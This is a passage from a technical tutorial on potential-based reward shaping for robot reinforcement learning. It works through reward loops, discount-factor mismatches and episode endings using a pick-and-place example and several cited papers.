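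*Beyond Imitation* uses a sparse reward of 0.2 for a grasp and 1 for success. If each grasp and drop took ten steps and γ were 0.99, repeating them forever would be worth about 2, twice the reward for success. But the paper fine-tunes partly trained policies. A policy that can already put objects in the container earns the reward for success from the start, and it may never repeat grasping and dropping often enough to learn that the loop is worth more. A policy trained from scratch would learn to grasp before it learned to put objects in the container.

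## Rewriting stage bonuses as differences of a potential

The standard way to remove a reward loop is to take back the bonus for reaching a stage when the robot loses that stage. Klassen shows this with the bicycle that moves along a row of states. The designer assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four states and 9 to the goal, then adds the change in potential to the usual reward of −1 per step. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back therefore gives −2 in total, the same as without the added rewards.

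That example has no discounting. With it, the added reward is F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

### The theorem and two proofs

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such an F to a task's reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. The potential can be any function of the state, even a bad one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* relies on this when it takes its potential from an AI model that interprets images, since the model's mistakes can't change the ranking of policies.

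Klassen's version of the theorem requires that the task have a finite number of states and that the next state depend only on the current state and action. If γ is 1, every policy must also reach a terminal state eventually, and that state must have a potential of 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that Φ must stay within fixed bounds if the task can go on forever, and that terminal states normally need a potential of 0 even when γ is below 1. F must also use the same γ as the learning algorithm.

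The first proof adds up F along the robot's path. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel in this telescoping sum, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, so F contributes −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever the robot does. The robot doesn't choose its starting state, so F doesn't change how policies rank.

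The second proof compares actions in the middle of an episode. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s, and let V(s) be the value of the best action there. If r is the task's own reward for the step, Q satisfies the *Bellman equation*

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

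Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the same task with F added, and Q − Φ solves it. With discounting the solution is unique, so the action values and state values with shaping are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, which is the potential of that state. In the pick-and-place example, the success reward is 10, and the potential is 0 for a free object, 1 for a grasped one and 3 for a lifted one. Just after the lift, the robot is 21 steps away from the success reward, so continuing is worth 10 × 0.99²¹ ≈ 8.10. Dropping the object puts the robot back at the start, which is worth 0.99 × 7.40 ≈ 7.32. Shaping lowers both values by 3, to 5.10 and 4.32. Continuing is better by 0.77 with or without shaping, calculated before rounding.

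Klassen points out that the same identities hold for any fixed policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls slightly short of the best return without shaping therefore falls short by the same amount with shaping. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

### Why no other form is safe for every task

The theorem also has a converse. According to Ng, Harada and Russell, every added reward F of another form makes a worse policy optimal in at least one task, though it may be harmless in many others. Without assuming more about the task, the designer can't rule out that F will lead to a worse policy.

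With R = 10, the entry bonuses in the example make dropping and regrasping worth more than placing the object. With R = 200, placing at once is worth about 151, while the best loop found so far, bobbing across the lift threshold, is worth 93.7. The bonuses therefore appear harmless at R = 200, but the designer would have to find every loop to be sure. With potential-based shaping, the designer doesn't need to search for loops in F.

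Conversely, a bonus F that doesn't come from a potential can change which path is best in some tasks. For such an F, there are two endless paths from the same state on which the discounted sums of F differ, say by 1. If the task's own discounted reward is 0.5 higher on the path with the lower sum of F, the robot should take that path, but adding F makes the other path's total 0.5 higher.

The 1999 proof assumed that any state could follow any other, so an object could jump from the table to the goal by itself. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved the converse under the much weaker assumption that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. A designer who knows only that objects can't make such jumps must therefore still use potential-based shaping if the shaping has to be safe for every task reward and all probabilities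 of the remaining moves.

Jenner and colleagues also describe a test that a designer can do by hand. If F comes from a potential, its discounted sum is the same on any two routes of two steps that share their first and last states. A robot holding a lifted object earns no entry bonus if it keeps still for two steps. If it lowers the object below the threshold and raises it again, it earns 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The sums differ, so no potential can produce these bonuses.

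### Converting the pick-and-place example

To convert the example, the designer removes both entry bonuses and adds F with the potentials 0, 1 and 3.

| Step | What happens | Φ before | Φ after | Old bonus | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The object lies free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The robot grasps the object | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = +0.99 |
| 6 and 7 | The robot holds the object | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 per step |
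| 8 | The robot lifts the object | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.99 × 3 − 1 = +1.97 |
| 9, if it loops | The robot drops the object | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3 |

Discounted to step 0, one round of the loop is worth

0.99 × 0.99⁵ − 0.01 × 0.99⁶ − 0.01 × 0.99⁷ + 1.97 × 0.99⁸ − 3 × 0.99⁹
≈ 0.9415 − 0.0094 − 0.0093 + 1.8178 − 2.7406 = 0.

The discounted sum is exactly zero. Someone checking a reward log has to apply the discount, because the undiscounted sum is 0.99 − 0.02 + 1.97 − 3 = −0.06.

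If the robot places the object instead of dropping it, the robot receives 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03 at each step while carrying it. At step 30 the task ends in a terminal state with potential 0, so F is −3 and the robot receives 10 − 3 = 7. The discounted values of F again add up to zero over the whole episode.

| Behavior | Value with entry bonuses | Value with F |
|---|---|---|
| Place the object at step 30 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
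| Drop it once, then place it at step 40 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Lift it and hold it forever | 2.8 | 0 |
| Drop and regrasp forever | 29.2 | 0 |
| Bob across the lift threshold forever | 93.7 | 0 |

Placing the object immediately is now the best of these for any positive R, whereas with entry bonuses it was best only if R was above about 123.

The penalty for dropping is essential. If the program sets negative values of F to zero, the robot loses no reward when it drops the object, so it can again collect bonuses by repeatedly dropping the object and picking it up. *AtomicRL* (2026), which splits long robot tasks into short ones and uses this form of shaping, specifies that F can be negative and is not clipped.

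A loop of k steps that starts and ends in state s has a discounted sum of (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. Lowering a lifted object below the lift threshold and raising it again earns −2.01 + 0.99 × 1.97 ≈ −0.06. Holding the object still for two steps earns the same amount, −0.03 − 0.99 × 0.03, so bobbing has no advantage over keeping still.

With negative potentials, the sum can even be positive. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 from each potential, so that a free object has −3, a grasped one −2 and a lifted one 0. Leaving the object alone now earns 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03 at every step. This is technically a reward loop and looks alarming in a log, but the discounted sum over an endless episode is 3, and every other policy gets the same total from shaping. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that one or more steps in a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy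 can raise its total by repeating the cycle.

### Choosing the stage values

The theorem allows any potential, but some make learning much faster than others.

Each stage's potential should be the sum of its own bonus and the bonuses for all earlier stages. In the example, "lifted" has a potential of 3 because the old bonuses were 1 for the grasp and 2 for the lift. Suppose the bonuses had been 2 for the grasp and 1 for the lift, and the designer had used them directly as potentials. Lifting a grasped object would then earn 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01, penalizing the robot for making progress. With cumulative potentials of 2 and 3, lifting earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97.

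*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) compared two potentials based on subgoals that people had suggested. One was high only in the subgoal states, so the agent lost the reward when it left them. The other grew with each subgoal achieved, and agents learned faster with it in two navigation tasks and a pick-and-place task.

The potential should also not fall when the robot correctly releases the object at the goal. For example, if the program computes Φ as 1 for holding the object plus 2 for having it in the air, setting the object down and opening the gripper takes Φ from 3 to 0, just as a drop does. Many tasks don't end at that moment, because the program first checks that the object stays in place. The robot then loses 3 for the release and receives the success reward only some steps later. Releasing the object is still the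 best policy, but a robot that has never succeeded has seen only the penalty for releasing it.

The solution is to add a stage, "released at the goal", with a potential of, say, 4. Releasing the object then earns 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96. If the robot has to lower the object first, the potential must also distinguish lowering it at the goal from lowering it anywhere else.

The potential should fall, however, when the robot really loses a stage. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress and uses the estimate as the potential. The estimate is meant to fall whenever the robot loses something it had achieved, since otherwise F could reward the action that lost it.

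#### Progress within a stage

With only three values, the potential doesn't guide the robot toward its first grasp. The designer can add guidance by letting Φ vary within a stage. For a free object, Φ could rise linearly from 0 when the gripper is 50 cm away to 0.9 when it touches the object. Moving the gripper from 50 cm to 40 cm would then earn 0.99 × 0.18 ≈ 0.18. Grasping still raises the potential because 0.9 is below the value for a grasped object.

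*AtomicRL* does something similar for any number of stages. It combines the current stage number with the progress within that stage, and scales the progress so that it always counts for less than one full stage.

In *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field*, Zhong and Lee (2026) use a smooth potential before the grasp, while the robot pushes an object into a pose that a gripper can grasp easily. The potential is k₁β^(k₂d), where β is between 0 and 1 and d is the distance from the object's current pose to a set of graspable poses. It rises as d falls. If d were only the distance to the nearest graspable pose, it would change abruptly whenever a different pose became the nearest, so they blend the distances to all of them.

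#### How large the values should be

The ideal potential is V itself, the value of each state under the best policy. V′ = V − Φ is then zero everywhere. Every step on the best path has a total reward of zero on average, and a mistake immediately lowers the reward by as much as it would otherwise lower later rewards. In the example, V is 7.40 at the start, 7.86 just after the grasp and 8.10 just after the lift. With these potentials, dropping the object at step 9 would lower the reward for that step by 0.77, the difference in value between carrying on and dropping it.

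A designer who knew V wouldn't need to train the robot, but a rough estimate of V can help. Klassen describes two estimates from the 1999 paper, both for grid worlds where each move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. In the first, the agent has to reach the opposite corner, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves still needed. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried half of this potential, in case the estimate was inaccurate.

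The second grid is closer to a staged robot task. The agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. If n is the number of subgoals it has achieved and t is the estimated number of steps from start to finish, the potential is

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The 0.5 is there because the agent is, on average, about halfway through its current leg, out of five. Φ is −0.9t before the first flag, −0.7t after it and −0.1t after the fourth. The formula assumes the legs all take about equally long. For a robot arm, a designer could replace the equal steps with the typical duration of each stage.

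### Loops that the conversion doesn't remove

The theorem compares a task with and without F, so if the task's own reward contains a loop, adding F does not remove it. If a designer adds F but forgets to delete the entry bonuses, dropping and regrasping the object still earns more reward than placing it.

The same applies to a success reward that the robot can collect again by nudging the object off the goal and back. If the robot collects a reward of 10 every two steps, its discounted return from the first placement is 10/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 503. No potential can fix this, because the loop comes from the task's own reward.

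A subtler problem arises when a program rewards comparisons between states. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to compare images from before and after a step and judge the robot's progress. The score for an advance is the progress made divided by the progress that remained, and the score for a setback is the progress lost divided by the progress the robot had. This keeps scores between −1 and 1 but makes them unsuitable as rewards by themselves.

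Take three states with true progress of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where the gripper is near the object, holds it and has lifted it. A perfectly accurate model would give these scores:

| Step | Change in progress | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to grasped | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3/0.8 = +0.375 |
| Grasped to lifted | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3/0.5 = +0.600 |
| Lifted to near (drop) | 0.8 to 0.2 | −0.6/0.8 = −0.750 |

The loop earns 0.225 before discounting, while staying in place earns 0. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, with one step per move, the loop is worth about 7.9, compared with the paper's success reward of 1. The loop would exist even if the model had no errors, because the score for going from one state to another isn't the difference between two values, one assigned to each state.

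Tan and colleagues convert the scores into a measure of progress at each moment and use it as the potential in F. This measure is the average of three estimates. Two compare the current state with a fixed one, either the start or the goal, so within an episode they depend only on the current state. The third adds up scores along the robot's path, so the same scene can get different potentials depending on how the robot reached it.

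### Potentials that depend on history or actions

The theorem requires Φ to be a function of a single state. If Φ also depends on part of the past, the state has to include that part.

Suppose Φ is the value of the highest stage the robot has reached so far in the episode. The first time the robot grasps the object, F is 0.99. If the robot then lifts and drops it, Φ stays at 3, and grasping it again earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. This removes the bonus for regrasping, as the designer intended. The terms of F still cancel along any path, so the total doesn't favor looping. But if the robot's inputs show only that the object is free, the same action in the same apparent state earns 0.99 in one case and −0.03 in the other. A learner that estimates one value per state can't represent both cases, so its estimates will mix them. Adding the highest stage to the inputs solves this.

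The flag-collecting task already did so, because its states record which flags the agent has picked up. Okudo and Yamada argue, less carefully, that a potential Φ(h) that depends on the history h preserves the best policy, and derive Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(h). The left side depends only on the state and action, but the right side depends on the history, so the equation makes sense only if the state includes the relevant history. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), whose potential also depends on earlier images, claims the standard form only for a process with an enlarged state. Zhong and Lee's potential also depends slightly on the history, because one of its terms uses the graspable pose selected earlier.

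*Beyond Pixels* (2026) puts the highest progress level reached so far into the state and adds a second potential that depends on it. Xu, Sun and colleagues object that under ordinary shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last step gets almost the same return as one that never grasped it. This follows from the theorem, because both robots failed and a reward that preserves the ranking of policies can't rank one above the other overall.

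The record of progress can change when the penalty arrives. With the ordinary potential, dropping a lifted object brings a penalty of 3 at once. With the highest-stage potential, dropping it brings no extra penalty, but the robot keeps getting −0.03 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of −3 over an endless episode. After a finite number of steps, the robot that once lifted the object still has a higher shaping total because of the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), which has to vanish for the guarantee to hold.

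*TwinBridge* (2026), which trains laboratory robots, also removes the gradual penalty. Its potential depends on the time and on the credit the robot has earned so far. Until the episode ends, F equals the new credit divided by γᵗ, multiplied by a constant. The division cancels the discount, so with γ = 0.99, F is 2.7 times as large at step 100 as at step 0 for the same credit. A robot that pulls a tube out and pushes it back in to the same depth earns no new credit, so F is zero. At the end of the episode, the potential returns to zero and the robot loses everything it gained from F in one step.

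Some programs also update the potential during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms still cancel if the program uses the same value for a state on arrival and on departure. They no longer cancel if the program later recomputes only one of these values, for example when it reuses stored experience.

A potential that depends on the action needs a different correction, because the shift Φ(s, a) varies between actions in the same state. The robot has to choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a) instead of the highest Q′(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues, who reproduced the reward cycle in a grid, proposed learning such a potential from the same advice to move right or down. They claimed that no correction was necessary if the potential started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues showed that this is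 false and that the method can settle on a worse policy. When they added the missing correction, good advice no longer made learning faster.

### What shaping can and cannot teach

If F never changes which policy is best, it may seem odd that it helps at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what it does. He considers Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step, it changes one estimate by a fraction of the error

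δ = reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping reward F with one that receives no shaping but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their tables throughout training.

The first grasp in the example shows why. Suppose the first learner's table starts at zero. Its error is 0.99 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0.99, all of it from F. The second learner's table starts at 0 for a free object and 1 for a grasped one, so its error is 0 + 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors stay equal. If the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, the extra Φ in the second table adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the next error, which equals F.

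The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Most common rules do this, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate, or taking it except for an occasional random action.

Potential-based shaping thus acts as a first guess about the value of each state, which experience gradually replaces. If a robot repeatedly grasps and lifts the object but never places it, the guess at first draws it toward lifting. As the robot learns that lifting has not led to success so far, its estimates approach −Φ(s) for every action, and it stops preferring lifting to dropping. Shaping can bring the robot close to success, but the robot has to find the success reward before this preference disappears.

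A shaping bonus based on a potential also can't teach a lasting preference that the task's own reward doesn't contain. If the designer wants the robot to grip a fragile object gently, a potential that is higher for gentle grips may lead the robot to try them sooner. But once training has converged, the robot will grip gently only if that helps it succeed at the task. If a gentle grip is a requirement, the task's reward should include it.

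A poor first guess can slow learning. According to the Brown University slides, a terrible potential can make the agent waste effort exploring the wrong states, although the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, finding the goal for the first time can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and each action always has the same result, the growth is only polynomial, because untried actions look better than those the agent has tried.

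By this standard, the example's potentials of 0, 1 and 3 are too low, since the true values are 7.40, 7.86 and 8.10. The designer could add 10 to the potential of every state except the terminal one. This lowers F by 0.1 on every step until the last, which discourages the robot from staying where it is. In theory, the best policy stays the same, but Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks.

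Wiewiora's proof covers values stored in a table and doesn't carry over exactly to the neural networks that most robots now use. Updating a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states, so training a network with F may give different results from starting it at Φ. Shaping is often more practical for networks, because adding F to the reward takes one line of code, whereas making a new network start with chosen values requires extra training or a change to its design.

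## Matching the discount in the shaping reward to the learner's

Potential-based shaping is only guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if F uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. A mismatch is easy to miss because it doesn't cause a crash. One common mistake is to leave the discount out of F and reward the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

### What a mismatch adds to the return

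Write γₛ for the discount factor in F and γ for the learner's. The shaping reward for one step then splits into two parts:

γₛΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γₛ − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is correctly matched shaping, and its discounted sum over an endless episode is −Φ(s₀). The discounted sum of the whole is therefore

−Φ(s₀) + (γₛ − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0. The first term is the same whatever the robot does. The second depends on which states the robot visits and how long it stays in them, so it can change which policy is best. Its effect depends on two signs:

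| | Φ positive | Φ negative |
|---|---|---|
| γₛ above γ | Staying earns reward | Staying costs reward |
| γₛ below γ | Staying costs reward | Staying earns reward |

If the robot stays forever in a state with potential Φ, the second term comes to

Φ × (γₛ − γ)/(1 − γ).

The denominator is small, so even a slight mismatch can have a large effect. If F uses 0.99 and the learner uses 0.999, the fraction is −9. The return from holding the lifted object forever, at its potential of 3, is then 27 lower than it should be, while the success reward in the example is only 10.

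### Plain differences with a discounting learner

With plain differences, γₛ is 1. In the pick-and-place example, the robot gets 1 for grasping the object, 2 for lifting it and −3 for dropping it. These add up to zero, but the penalty comes last, so discounting shrinks it the most. With γ = 0.99, one round of the loop is worth

0.99⁵ + 2 × 0.99⁸ − 3 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.951 + 1.845 − 2.741 ≈ 0.056.

Repeated forever, the loop is worth 0.056/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.58. This still meets the definition of a reward loop once discounting is included, but the robot can get more, 2.80, by lifting the object once and never putting it down.

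| Behavior | Entry bonuses | Plain differences | Matched F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the object at step 30 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Lift it and hold it forever | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Bob across the lift threshold forever | 93.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Drop and regrasp forever | 29.2 | 0.58 | 0 |

This order follows from the formula. When γₛ is 1, the factor in front of the sum is 1 − γ, and the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the second term is a weighted average of the potentials the robot will pass through. The robot raises that average by reaching the highest potential quickly and staying there, and lowers it by dropping the object. Plain differences therefore mostly remove the incentive to loop, but add an incentive to stall.

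Whether the robot stalls depends on R. Success has a potential of 0 in the table, as the theorem requires, so placing the object earns R − 3 on the last step. Holding it earns nothing further, so holding is better whenever R is below 3, regardless of γ or how long placement takes. With R = 1, a common choice, placing the object at step 30 is worth 1.3, while holding it is still worth 2.8.

Matched shaping avoids this by subtracting reward for each step spent in an advanced stage. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show this penalty as a separate term by writing their shaping reward as the plain difference plus (γ − 1)Φ(s′). For the lifted object, the second term is −0.03 per step. It makes holding forever worth 0 instead of 2.8, though it can look like a mistake in a reward log, and a designer may be tempted to remove it.

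### An undiscounted learner, and negative potentials

The reverse mistake is to build F with a discount of 0.99 and train with γ = 1. F still subtracts 0.03 per step while the robot carries the lifted object, but the learner doesn't discount later rewards, so this penalty has no discounting to offset. Placing the object at step 30 gives a return of 9.31 instead of 10.

A loss of 0.69 hardly matters when R is 10. But when R is 1, the robot would do better to leave the object alone if the task required holding it in the air for 33 steps or more. The penalty also favors less advanced stages, since it is 0.01 per step for dragging a grasped object along the table, a third of the penalty for carrying it.

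Negative potentials reverse the effect. Leaving the object alone earns 0.03 per step with the shifted potentials from earlier (−3 for a free object, −2 for a grasped one and 0 for a lifted one) and success kept at 0. The table compares the two sets of potentials with γ = 1, R = 10 and a limit of 200 steps, assuming the last state keeps its potential when time runs out.

| Behavior | Potentials 0, 1, 3 | Potentials −3, −2, 0 |
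|---|---|---|
| Place the object at step 30 | 9.31 | 13.21 |
| Never touch it | 0 | 6.00 |
| Lift it and hold it until the limit | −2.79 | 3.21 |
| Wait 169 steps, then place it at step 199 | 9.31 | 18.28 |

With negative potentials, the best of these policies does nothing for 169 steps and then completes the task just before the limit. As with the undiscounted loop from entry bonuses, raising R doesn't help, and the fault would show only in the time to success.

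A reward log can show the same pattern even when the two discount factors match, because most logs add up rewards without discounting them. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, the potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. An agent that stays near the start for all 324 steps collects about 3.24 from the per-step part of F, while an agent that succeeds in 20 steps collects about 0.1. The shaping reward and the learner both use a discount factor of 0.99, so the discounted totals are nearly equal.

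### Action chunks and control rates

The simplest safeguard is for the reward code to read γ from the learner's settings instead of hard-coding it. A hard-coded value is risky because γ can differ between tasks. In its simulated experiments, *Event2Reward* uses γ = 0.99 for one set of tasks and 0.998 for the other three.

The discount also has to cover the right number of steps. The policies in those experiments choose a chunk of up to five actions at once, and the learner treats the chunk as a single decision. For a chunk of k steps, *Event2Reward* therefore uses γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state after the whole chunk, and the learner also discounts the following chunk by γᵏ. If F omitted the exponent, a five-step chunk would have γₛ = 0.998 against a learner's discount of 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.990. The fraction (γₛ − γ)/(1 − γ) would then be about 0.8, compared with 1 for the plain-difference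 mistake.

Changing how often the robot acts causes a similar problem. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan et al.) derives the discount from elapsed time, as γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of a step and λ is a fixed rate. Halving the step length should therefore change γ from 0.99 to its square root, about 0.995. If the learner gets the new value and F keeps the old one, the total discounted penalty for holding the lifted object forever is about 3 too large.

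They also show that as the steps get very short, the shaping reward F per unit of time approaches dΦ/dt − λΦ, the rate at which progress changes minus an amount proportional to the robot's current progress. Plain differences give only the first term.

### The argument and evidence in Robo-Dopamine

Tan and colleagues explicitly argue against plain differences. They write out the discounted sum of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), group the terms by state, and let the episode length go to infinity, which leaves

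−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

This is the mismatch formula with γₛ = 1. They conclude that the robot will look for a state with high progress and stay there instead of completing the task, and they call this a "semantic trap".

The algebra is right, but the conclusion needs another assumption. Progress in their system runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a completed task, so a robot that finishes and stays finished has a higher average than one that stops at 0.9. Stopping early is better only if finishing resets the potential to zero, as in the pick-and-place example, or if the last part of the task is risky.

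The second case is probably common in precise assembly. Suppose a robot has reached a progress of 0.8. An attempt to finish either succeeds or knocks progress back to 0.2, from which the robot takes 20 steps to return to 0.8. Suppose also that γ = 0.98, the value Tan and colleagues use on real robots. With plain differences, a failure subtracts 0.6 immediately and the recovery adds a discounted 0.6 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.4, for a net loss of about 0.2. Success gains 0.2, and waiting gains nothing. If plain differences are the only reward, the robot should try only if it has at least an even chance of success. Adding a success reward of 1 lowers the threshold to about 14%. With matched shaping and the same success reward, trying is better than waiting forever at any chance above zero.

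Their own reward is the matched form plus 1 on success, which the system declares when estimated progress reaches 0.95. In a test on three real-world tasks, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% when they removed what they call policy-invariant reward shaping. They report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stopped there, as the formula predicts for plain differences. But they don't specify the reward that replaced it. If the replacement also lacked the separate success reward, the 43.7-point fall reflects more than the missing discount, so the test is only weak evidence about the discount.

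*FlowDPG* reports a similar stall with a different cause. One test removed the bonus for completing a stage but kept the reward for progress within it, and left the discount unchanged. The learned values were then not much higher for finishing a stage than for hovering near its end, and stage coverage ended at 76%.

On real robots, the full Robo-Dopamine system averaged 95.2% success over eight tasks, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a success reward only. In simulation the two were nearly equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, though Robo-Dopamine needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of its final success rate. These comparisons test the progress model and the shaping together.

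*Event2Reward* later tested Robo-Dopamine's progress model on four sets of ten simulated tasks, using matched discounts in the shaping reward throughout. Averaged over training, the success rate with this shaping was the same as with the success reward alone on one set, 3.5 and 0.6 points higher on two others, and 2.9 points lower on the fourth. The test used only one of the model's three progress estimates, which may have weakened the results. Still, correct discounting evidently doesn't make up for a potential that gives little guidance.

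### When plain differences are harmless

If the learner doesn't discount, plain differences are the matched form, and every loop sums to exactly zero.

When the learner discounts future rewards, undiscounted differences in potential don't cause stalling if success has the highest potential and keeps it when the episode ends. If success has a potential of 4 in the example, placing the object earns R + 1 on the last step instead of R − 3, so it beats holding the object for any positive R. When the program doesn't reset the final potential, ending the episode gives the same total shaping reward as staying at that potential forever, so the robot loses nothing by finishing.

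Even then, plain differences can favor a slower route. Suppose the robot could push the object closer to the goal first, grasp it at step 20, lift it at step 23 and place it at step 28. This is two steps faster than the usual route, so it scores higher on the task itself, 7.55 against 7.40. With plain differences and a potential of 4 for success, the usual route scores higher, 10.93 against 10.71, because the robot reaches the advanced stages earlier. Placing the object two steps late may be acceptable, but matched shaping would have avoided this change in the best policy.

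#### Counting the steps that remain

A negative potential can also make plain differences safe. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how many steps the robot still needs. The reward for each action is the predicted number before it minus the predicted number after it. This is a plain difference whose potential is the negative of that prediction.

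They use γ = 0.9 and split the reward as in the mismatch formula. One part is ordinary shaping. The other, which they call the "core reward", is (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so a robot with 10 steps to go loses 1 per step, and the loss shrinks as it gets closer. From 10 steps away, going straight to the goal is worth 6.5, and waiting five steps first reduces this to 3.8. A loop can still have a positive total. If the robot gets within 5 steps of the goal, drops the object and is 10 steps away again, one round is worth 1.1. Repeating the loop forever is worth 2.4, much less than the 6.5 for going straight to the goal.

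The core reward is also the robot's only incentive to finish, because there is no separate success reward. If Ghasemipour and colleagues had used matched shaping by itself, every policy would have had the same total reward over an endless episode, so training would not have favored one over another. In the LanguageTable environment, practice with this reward raised success from 45% to 75% while adding only 10% to the robot time.

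#### Progress as the only reward

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses plain differences without a separate success reward, but its potential is positive. Its model identifies the first unfinished subtask, estimates progress within it, and combines this with credit for completed subtasks to give a total from 0 to 1. For each 20-step chunk, the reward is the discounted sum of the plain differences in this total, with γ = 0.997.

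Matched shaping would give such a chunk a reward of γ²⁰Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a robot waiting at a progress of 0.9 would lose about 0.05 per chunk, whereas in Grana it loses nothing. But matched shaping alone would again rank all policies equally, and a completed task has the highest progress, so Grana's plain form is a sensible choice as long as the final state keeps its value.

One of their examples shows how little a loop would earn. A robot assembling a model airplane has completed six of nine subtasks and spends 250 video frames inserting a screw, which raises total progress by about 0.098. It then drops the screw and loses all of it. If each frame counts as one step, the failed attempt still has a positive discounted value, about 0.023, because the gains come before the loss. The robot takes another 571 frames to start making progress again, so repeating this failure forever would be worth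 about 0.025. The second attempt succeeds and is worth about 0.074, discounted from its own start.

Cao and colleagues trained policies with these rewards on recorded attempts at two tasks. The policies succeeded in 65.0% of 20 trials at inserting a star and 66.7% of 12 trials at moving tubes to a rack, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for the best competing reward model. Every reward model used the same plain differences, so the results support Grana's progress estimates but don't show whether matched shaping plus a success reward would have done better. Learning from recordings also gives a policy fewer chances to discover stalling than practice on a robot would.

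On two longer assembly tasks, Grana also uses progress differences to weight the recorded actions that the policy learns to imitate. Each action gets a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how much progress changed at that step. The mismatch formula doesn't apply here because these differences aren't summed into a return, so there is no learner's discount to match. Matched shaping would do harm in this case. At a progress of 0.9, an action that raises progress by 0.0006 gets full weight under the paper's thresholds for a nine-subtask task. With γ = 0.997, the matched form would turn that gain into −0.0021, which is low enough to reduce the weight to zero.

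## How episodes end: time limits, success and drops

When the discount factors match, the terms of F cancel from one step to the next. No later step cancels the potential of an episode's last state, so the result also depends on how the program handles that state.

### What remains after the last step

After T steps, the telescoping sum of the shaping rewards leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term vanishes in an endless episode, but in a finite one it rewards the robot for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. In the pick-and-place example, with potentials of 0, 1 and 3, the robot keeps these amounts:

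| Object at the time limit | T = 50 | T = 200 | No discounting, any T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasped | 0.61 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Lifted | 1.82 | 0.40 | 3 |

The robot earns the same total reward whenever it lifts the object, whether at step 8 or just before the time limit.

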